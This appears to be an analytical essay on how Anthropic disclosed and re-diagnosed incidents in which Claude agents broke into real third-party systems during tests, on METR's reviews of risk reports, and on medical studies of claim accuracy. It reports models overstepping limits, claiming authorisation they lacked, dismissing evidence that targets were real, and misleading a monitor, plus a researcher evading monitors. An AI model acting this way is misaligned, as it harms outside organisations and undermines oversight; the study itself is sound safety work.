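For n = 1,000 this is about 96%, so the reviewer would find an affected run only about 4% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Even that sample would include a run from each of the three incidents only about 13% of the time, because four of the six affected runs belonged to the Opus 4.7 case and the other two incidents had one run each.

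Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before July the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. That helps explain why an April attack went unnoticed for about three months.

Searching all 141,006 runs avoided the sampling problem, but Anthropic had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. It said it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that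 Irregular had built that exercise too.

The total was now seven runs, and the date of the earliest known attack had moved three months earlier. Neither sampling the original 141,006 nor reading all of them could have found the fourth incident.

In a letter of August 10, 22 members of Congress asked whether Anthropic believed it had identified every unauthorised action and, if not, what prevented a complete count (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply hadn't settled whether the three incidents were the only ones. By then Anthropic knew that it had missed some transcripts, but its post of August 31 referred to three incidents and didn't mention the gap. Anthropic hasn't said when it found the fourth incident, so it may still have been checking.

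Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

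This is reassuring but not conclusive, because four cases is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A Claude reviewer can also be misled by what a transcript says. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large scan did catch the Mythos 5 incident, but similar claims in another transcript could have misled a Claude reviewer.

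### From a setup error to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic had judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. Anthropic concluded from the models' chains of thought that Claude had therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it encountered were simulated. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* shortened this explanation to "Anthropic blames a misconfiguration."

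The July report contained evidence against this explanation. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In their August 10 letter, members of Congress also noted that Anthropic's own research had found that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour. They asked whether the company had run any test that didn't depend on that reasoning.

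Anthropic changed its diagnosis in stages. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who complained that the company had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that explanation. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that its preliminary investigation pointed to two alignment failures as well as the operational one, but that several questions were still open.

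Anthropic reached firmer conclusions in its September 9 report. It found "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said its first analysis had been "constrained due to our desire to disclose incidents in a timely manner".

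The statement Calvin quotes is still defensible if read narrowly, since Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise. But a driver who runs someone over to make a delivery on time has no sinister goal either, and nobody would blame the accident on the delivery schedule alone.

### Testing what the models believed

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called about 1% real and 72% simulated, and it didn't address the question for the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies had to answer and the original didn't, but even of the evidence the original did classify, it called less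 than 2% real.

The researchers also paused the transcripts at many points and inserted questions from a human. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

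This method's weakness is that the wording of a question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When then asked who had granted that authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. In the exchange that Anthropic published, the second question also asked what Claude should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant, so the wording may have prompted some of those concessions.

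Resampling relies less on a model's statements about itself. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit the evidence the model sees, and have it continue many times. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was fake, stronger signs that the target was real should stop it.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but carried on in about 45% of reruns either way |
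| Mythos 5 | An added line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading pages or data |
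| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | It stopped within ten actions in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of reruns |

Mythos 5 detected the stronger evidence but was about as likely to continue as before, which is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it had permission to proceed, so it responded to a clear prohibition but not to proof that the company was real.

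The research model's 5.5% stopping rate undermines one of July's more hopeful findings. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped without being asked, although it warned against reading too much into three cases. The reruns suggest that the model was lucky to stop when it did. If it had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If runs that don't stop early also tend not to stop later, the attack could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

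The reruns start after the model has already misbehaved, so they partly measure its tendency to carry on with whatever it was doing. Anthropic found that this tendency is strong. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. AI graders classified many of the results, and the researchers couldn't check them all by hand. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

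Finally, Anthropic examined the models' activations, the internal numbers from which they produce their text, using a tool that describes these in a paragraph. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those (19%), the tool's description indicated that the model's surroundings were real. The model may have had doubts that it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool wrongly suggests doubts when a model has none. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, but the other tests make a good case for biased reasoning without them.

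A separate incident also supports the new diagnosis. On October 23 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published a joint review of the July test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even after the institute repeatedly told it that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. This is worse than the September result, in which one plain statement ended the original attack.

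Anthropic found no single root cause in the training for why Mythos 5 behaved worse than its other models, but it disclosed a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. It now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. A later experiment with a wider range of such tasks reduced the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better.

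The faulty setup was still a large part of the cause. When the researchers let the research model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times during the January incident, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.

### Early notice and its cost

Anthropic was right to warn the affected organisations within days. The two it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins, and they could hardly repair the damage until they knew. If Anthropic had waited for the 481-million-transcript scan, those organisations would have heard more than a month later. Because of the search error, Anthropic didn't find the January attack for at least six months, and couldn't warn the affected organisation until then.

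Publishing quickly was worthwhile, even though it made the count likely to be wrong. Anthropic had said that the report reflected its current understanding and would be updated. Anthropic could have made this clearer by writing that it had found three incidents *so far*.

The mistake about the cause is harder to excuse. The victims could change their passwords without knowing whether Claude had reasoned honestly. Anthropic could have published the same facts on the same day and said that it didn't yet know why the models had continued. Lack of time explains why the analysis was thin, but not why the company drew a conclusion from it, particularly one more favorable to its own models.

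Anthropic took 32 days to partly correct the diagnosis and 41 to fully correct it. It openly said that its earlier claim had been wrong, which OpenAI had not done when it changed its account of how it discovered the Hugging Face attack. But the new diagnosis didn't reach everyone who had heard the old one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* still attributed the incidents to the mistake that had given the models internet access.

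Outsiders might have helped correct it sooner if they had seen the evidence. On July 30 Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week. Casar was still asking for logs on September 2, and the September 9 report announced the transcript's release.

The September report also contained new mistakes, despite six weeks of extra work. It stated that the malicious package had been available for about 90 minutes and that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. A day later, Anthropic corrected the time to less than an hour and the number of systems to one. The July report, though hurried, had been closer to the corrected account on both points.

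### METR's investigation

In July Anthropic was still discussing an outside review with METR. By September 9 the two had signed an extendable agreement for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI, where its investigators couldn't study the weeks before and after the attack.

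In its July report, Anthropic mentioned plans to let METR sample from the relevant models, but the September description of the agreement mentions neither the models nor their training data. The Decoder reported that METR wants access to both for a full investigation. Access to the training data would matter because Anthropic couldn't find a root cause by itself.

The first eight weeks should have ended by early November. On December 5, METR's home page featured its OpenAI investigation and other work on Anthropic, but no findings on these four incidents. METR's *Updates* list had none in late November either, although it also omitted the OpenAI investigation. The revised account of why Claude attacked real organisations in these tests is still Anthropic's own, and the public can check it against only one of the seven transcripts.

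## Outside reviews of risk reports: from document reading to eleven weeks inside

METR hasn't yet published findings on those four incidents, but in 2026 it published four reviews of what Anthropic says about the dangers of its own models. For the first, in March, METR relied on documents from Anthropic. By the last, in November, its staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees, and they doubted a public statement Anthropic had made in August.

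### What a risk report claims

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing such risks, calls for a report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy is vaguer about outside review, which Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking.

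A system card describes one model and usually comes out the day that model is released. A risk report covers a company's models over several months, including some that only its own staff can use and that the public may never have heard of. A model can therefore be on sale for months before a risk report covers it. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2".

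That chapter addresses whether a model might act against people's wishes where the consequences could be disastrous, and its answer rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. The fifth is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misbehaviour. Because the claims are numbered, a reviewer can accept the conclusion and still reject a particular step, as METR has done more than once. The chapter also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

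Another chapter covers automated research and development, the risk that AI speeds up research, especially on AI itself, so much that people can't make the results safe in time. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August. It gave the same rating to misalignment, which it had previously rated "very low".

### Three reviews based on documents

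| METR's review | What METR had | Time since Anthropic's report | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 12: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other internal material | 29 days after the first version | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several steps weak |
| May 8: automated research | The February report and some non-public material | More than two months | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
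| October 20: misalignment | The internal version of the August report only | 67 days | Questioned the methods, agreed that the risk was low |
| November 5: automated research | Public and private versions of the August report, eleven weeks of data and interviews | 83 days | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The March review assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 would deliberately undermine the people using it. METR was mainly worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better than usual. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

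A reviewer working before the release couldn't have had that evidence. It is decent evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour or a model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. The review also came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed, its answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging such things anyway. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without taking it over completely. Six months later, METR reported roughly that.

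METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests of the model. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the more useful finding that Anthropic had reached a reassuring conclusion without adequate support.

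METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with Anthropic, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month before.

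In both March and May, METR reviewed the original text and a corrected version, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is good practice because if reviewers publish only their opinion of the corrected text, a developer can get a favorable review by fixing its mistakes in private, and readers won't learn how reliable its first attempts are.

Reviewers can't check some claims in a risk report just by reading it. For example, Anthropic's argument depends partly on software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded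 that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Someone who had only read a description of the monitors would probably have missed both the weakness and the reason it mattered less than it seemed.

The October review went back to document reading. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR made only small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

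### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The work METR published on November 5 was much larger. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many working days as the three investigators spent in OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of agreed topics, excluding especially sensitive ones.

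METR examined whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than it used to, and if so, how much of the change is due to AI. To measure improvement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year, though this doesn't mean its models are twice as good.

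Access to unreleased models mattered here. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system card put the ratio at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models also make it hard to argue that the scores reflect a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the scores that way.

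The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within METR's main method. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower ratio. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

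The benchmark itself may also overstate progress. Infobae mentions two reasons METR gave: the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but called that number very uncertain, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees' estimates were much more dramatic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given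 them little thought and because a company doesn't speed up by as much as its individual employees do. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. A team that stopped after two weeks, or after six days, might have published one of the earlier views.

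### The warning threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, meant to give early warning of danger. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research much faster, but the company didn't think the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", or stop registering further improvement, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

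METR cautiously disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

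"Plausible" is the better word. The benchmark estimate is just under two, and its interval includes two, so it can't show whether the true figure is above or below two. The answer also depends on how one reads the definition. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. But METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's researchers were presumably getting some help from AI by then. The ratio would be higher if the baseline were a period before any such help.

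METR had an advantage over the August report, because two more models finished training between August and October and a change of slope is easier to see with more points. Anthropic's statement may have been a fair reading of the data it had. But an early-warning threshold isn't much use if the company waits until it is sure, and Anthropic's own doubts in August were a reason to say it might have crossed the threshold.

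The correction took 83 days. At the speed METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months, so even a fairly quick review of AI progress is partly out of date by the time it is finished. Anthropic has promised its own report on where it stands against the policy.

### Evidence that readers can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR states at the top of the published version that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR saw. In a few cases, Anthropic also judged information too sensitive to show METR.

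The 1.9 figure is therefore the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, which may not be the part that persuaded METR. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and dispute the method. Nobody outside the two organisations can examine the rest of the evidence, so neither readers nor other evaluators could tell if METR had misread it.

As at OpenAI, METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

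thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The full report might convince some readers and make others more doubtful. According to Infobae, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

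Redaction on this scale is unusual for METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. But the subject in November was how a leading company makes progress, which is what its competitors would most like to know.

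Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Publishing exactly what was driving the speedup, McCandlish argued, risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right call and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

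The roadmap argument is good if the redacted evidence describes methods, because a research trick that doubles one company's pace would do the same for its rivals. The argument is weaker for evidence that shows only how fast Anthropic is moving, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. The safety and commercial arguments also support the same redactions, so nobody can tell from the redactions which argument was decisive in a close case.

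Anthropic could show METR's full report to a second evaluator or to the government under a duty of secrecy. This would let someone check METR's reasoning while protecting Anthropic's methods. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### Terms that decide independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, although it accepted free use of the company's models, as it had with OpenAI. Donations fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic therefore has little influence over METR's income, but it controls access that METR can't get elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

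Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside the company with access like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay its evaluator, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better. A firm that depends on a client for a large contract has a reason to avoid upsetting that client, even without being asked.

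A veto gives a company more power than redaction does, because the company can block the whole review. Anthropic had a veto over the October 20 review and didn't use it, but reviewers who know about a veto may still soften their draft. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

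On October 14, METR set out its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An employee who has noticed a problem is more likely to mention it when no manager is listening. But to stop leaks, the companies and evaluators had been discussing having company staff observe the evaluators as they work. Timely publication matters because a company that can't change a finding may still be able to delay it until few people care.

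The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Under the terms CNA describes, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

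McCandlish said that the November assessment had begun well before this arrangement and was separate from it, so the heavy redactions in November don't test the new terms. The terms will first be tested when Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a particular redaction is narrow enough.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says approval rights over new evaluators help build a working relationship while they learn how its models operate. That may be reasonable for a few months, but readers of such a review should know that Anthropic could have blocked its publication. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have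 signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Testing before release

None of these reviews delayed a release. Outsiders who test a model before release are better placed to delay it, but they have sometimes had very little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing by its staff and outside groups from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release.

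Outside groups still test models before release. METR's list of publications includes summaries of "predeployment" evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 26, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22. "Predeployment" means only that the testing came before release, and finding no problems in three days is much weaker evidence than finding none in three months. A system card that mentions outside testers should say how many days they had and whether they tested the final version.

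Even a long pre-release test misses models that a company never sells. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one such model, and the models that had helped Anthropic speed up were also unsold as of November. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. An AI that helps build its successor starts doing so on the first day the company uses it internally, which is a good reason to review companies at regular intervals as well as test each product.

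The US government now wants outside reviews too. Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI executives signed in September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Indian Express points out that it doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check.

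## What medical research shows about speed, accuracy and framing

Medical research can provide a better estimate of how often hurried claims need correcting than a few dozen disputed AI announcements can, because outsiders rarely look into AI claims that nobody disputes. Medical researchers often post a result online as a preprint, before other scientists have reviewed it, and later publish it in a journal. University press officers describe many of these results for reporters, who then describe them for the public. The versions usually remain available, so anyone can compare hundreds of them.

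### From preprint to journal

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared 184 biomedical preprints with their journal versions, all published by April 30, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the preprints, 87 were about COVID-19 and 97 were about other subjects. Four of the researchers read each pair of abstracts and marked every change in meaning. They called a change major if it replaced a main conclusion with a different one, rather than strengthening, weakening or slightly altering it.

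Major changes appeared in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts (15 papers) and 7.2% of the others (7 papers). Conclusions about COVID-19 probably did change more often, but with groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about half a percentage point to 19 points. Only one of the 184 journal abstracts contradicted its preprint.

These figures aren't error rates. About a third of the changes the researchers marked added new findings. A team that studies 50 patients in March and 200 in April can revise its conclusion without having made a mistake in March. A conclusion can also be wrong in both versions. Some authors post a preprint only after a first round of review, so the comparison misses their earliest mistakes.

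The comparison also can't isolate the effect of speed, because COVID-19 was a new disease, data were accumulating every week, and scientists had strong career reasons to publish first. Journals also moved faster, publishing the median COVID-19 paper 19 days after its preprint, compared with 101 days for the others. Reviewers therefore had less time to find mistakes, which may have reduced the number of changes. Only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints from those months had been published in a journal by the end of April, and the worst may never have been.

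Some abstracts with major changes differed from their preprints by only a few words, so software that counts changed words can miss major changes. A reader comparing OpenAI's two August accounts of the Hugging Face attack could similarly have missed the difference between "could have" and "should have".

Peer review is also much less thorough than a good incident investigation, because reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. Reviewers given only OpenAI's July statement would probably have accepted its explanation of the agents' motives. The 7.2% figure may therefore greatly understate how often a full investigation would change a first account.

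Brierley and colleagues cite other comparisons that fit theirs fairly well. One found that journal versions reported methods modestly better than preprints did. Another, by Kataoka and others, found more "spin" in the preprints of COVID-19 drug trials and similar randomised studies, meaning positive language about results that could easily have been due to chance.

### From press release to news

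Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied spin at the next stage. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the journal papers and 668 news stories about them. They then looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

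- advice that was more direct than anything in the paper
- a stronger claim of cause and effect than the paper made, when the study had found only a correlation
- a claim about people when the study was of animals, cells or a simulation, and the paper itself made no such claim

A paper might report that people who drink more wine have higher rates of cancer, and its press release might say that wine increases the risk.

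Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019).

| Exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases containing it | News containing it when the release did | News containing it when the release didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
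| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The figures for cause and effect are almost the same in both periods. The link for advice disappeared, perhaps because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. If a study found that chocolate might reduce the risk of a disease and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the researchers had to count the warning as exaggerated advice. Claims about people based on animal studies became less common, probably because many of the universities had promised to mention animal research openly in their press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, which applied the original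 method to 534 releases from major journals, had broadly similar results.

Reporters probably often copy exaggeration from press releases, but these studies show only a correlation. An exciting paper with ambiguous wording might lead a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. A scientist who approves an overstated release may also overstate the result in interviews. Reporters add some exaggeration themselves too, as they did when they turned Hugging Face's careful wording about the five stolen datasets into a flat statement.

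*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether the wording itself matters. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 draft releases, which the researchers randomly assigned to four groups. For one group, they suggested claims that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only an irrelevant synonym. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each belonged to.

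News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better-matched claims and 52% of the time when they hadn't, a small difference but larger than chance would easily explain. The main claims in the stories matched 62% and 60% of the time, a difference that could well be due to chance. When the researchers compared releases by what they actually said instead of by random group, the gap for headlines was much bigger, 60% against 32%, but this is again a correlation.

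The randomised effect was small partly because the groups ended up so alike. Most of the untouched drafts were already cautious, and press offices rejected many suggestions. The sentence about cause and effect offers a better test, because 40% of releases contained one when the researchers had suggested it and only 17% did otherwise. In the news, the shares were 15% and 10%. If the suggestions caused both differences, the proportion of added sentences that reached the news was roughly

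(15 − 10) / (40 − 17) ≈ 22%

The correlational comparison produced nearly the same result. Such a sentence appeared in 20% of stories when the release included one and in under 1% when it didn't. This agreement suggests that reporters were following the releases, although the five-point difference in the news could be due to chance.

Many careful press releases reach the news, though overstating a result may sometimes help a little. In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims, but the trial was too small to rule out a drop of about nine percentage points. The two British university studies also found no clear advantage for exaggerated releases. Bratton and colleagues report one exception, a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

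Press offices can also change their habits. Before the researchers suggested any changes, over 30% of the trial's drafts about observational studies warned readers about cause and effect, up from under 10% in 2014–15. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a decline in overstated claims.

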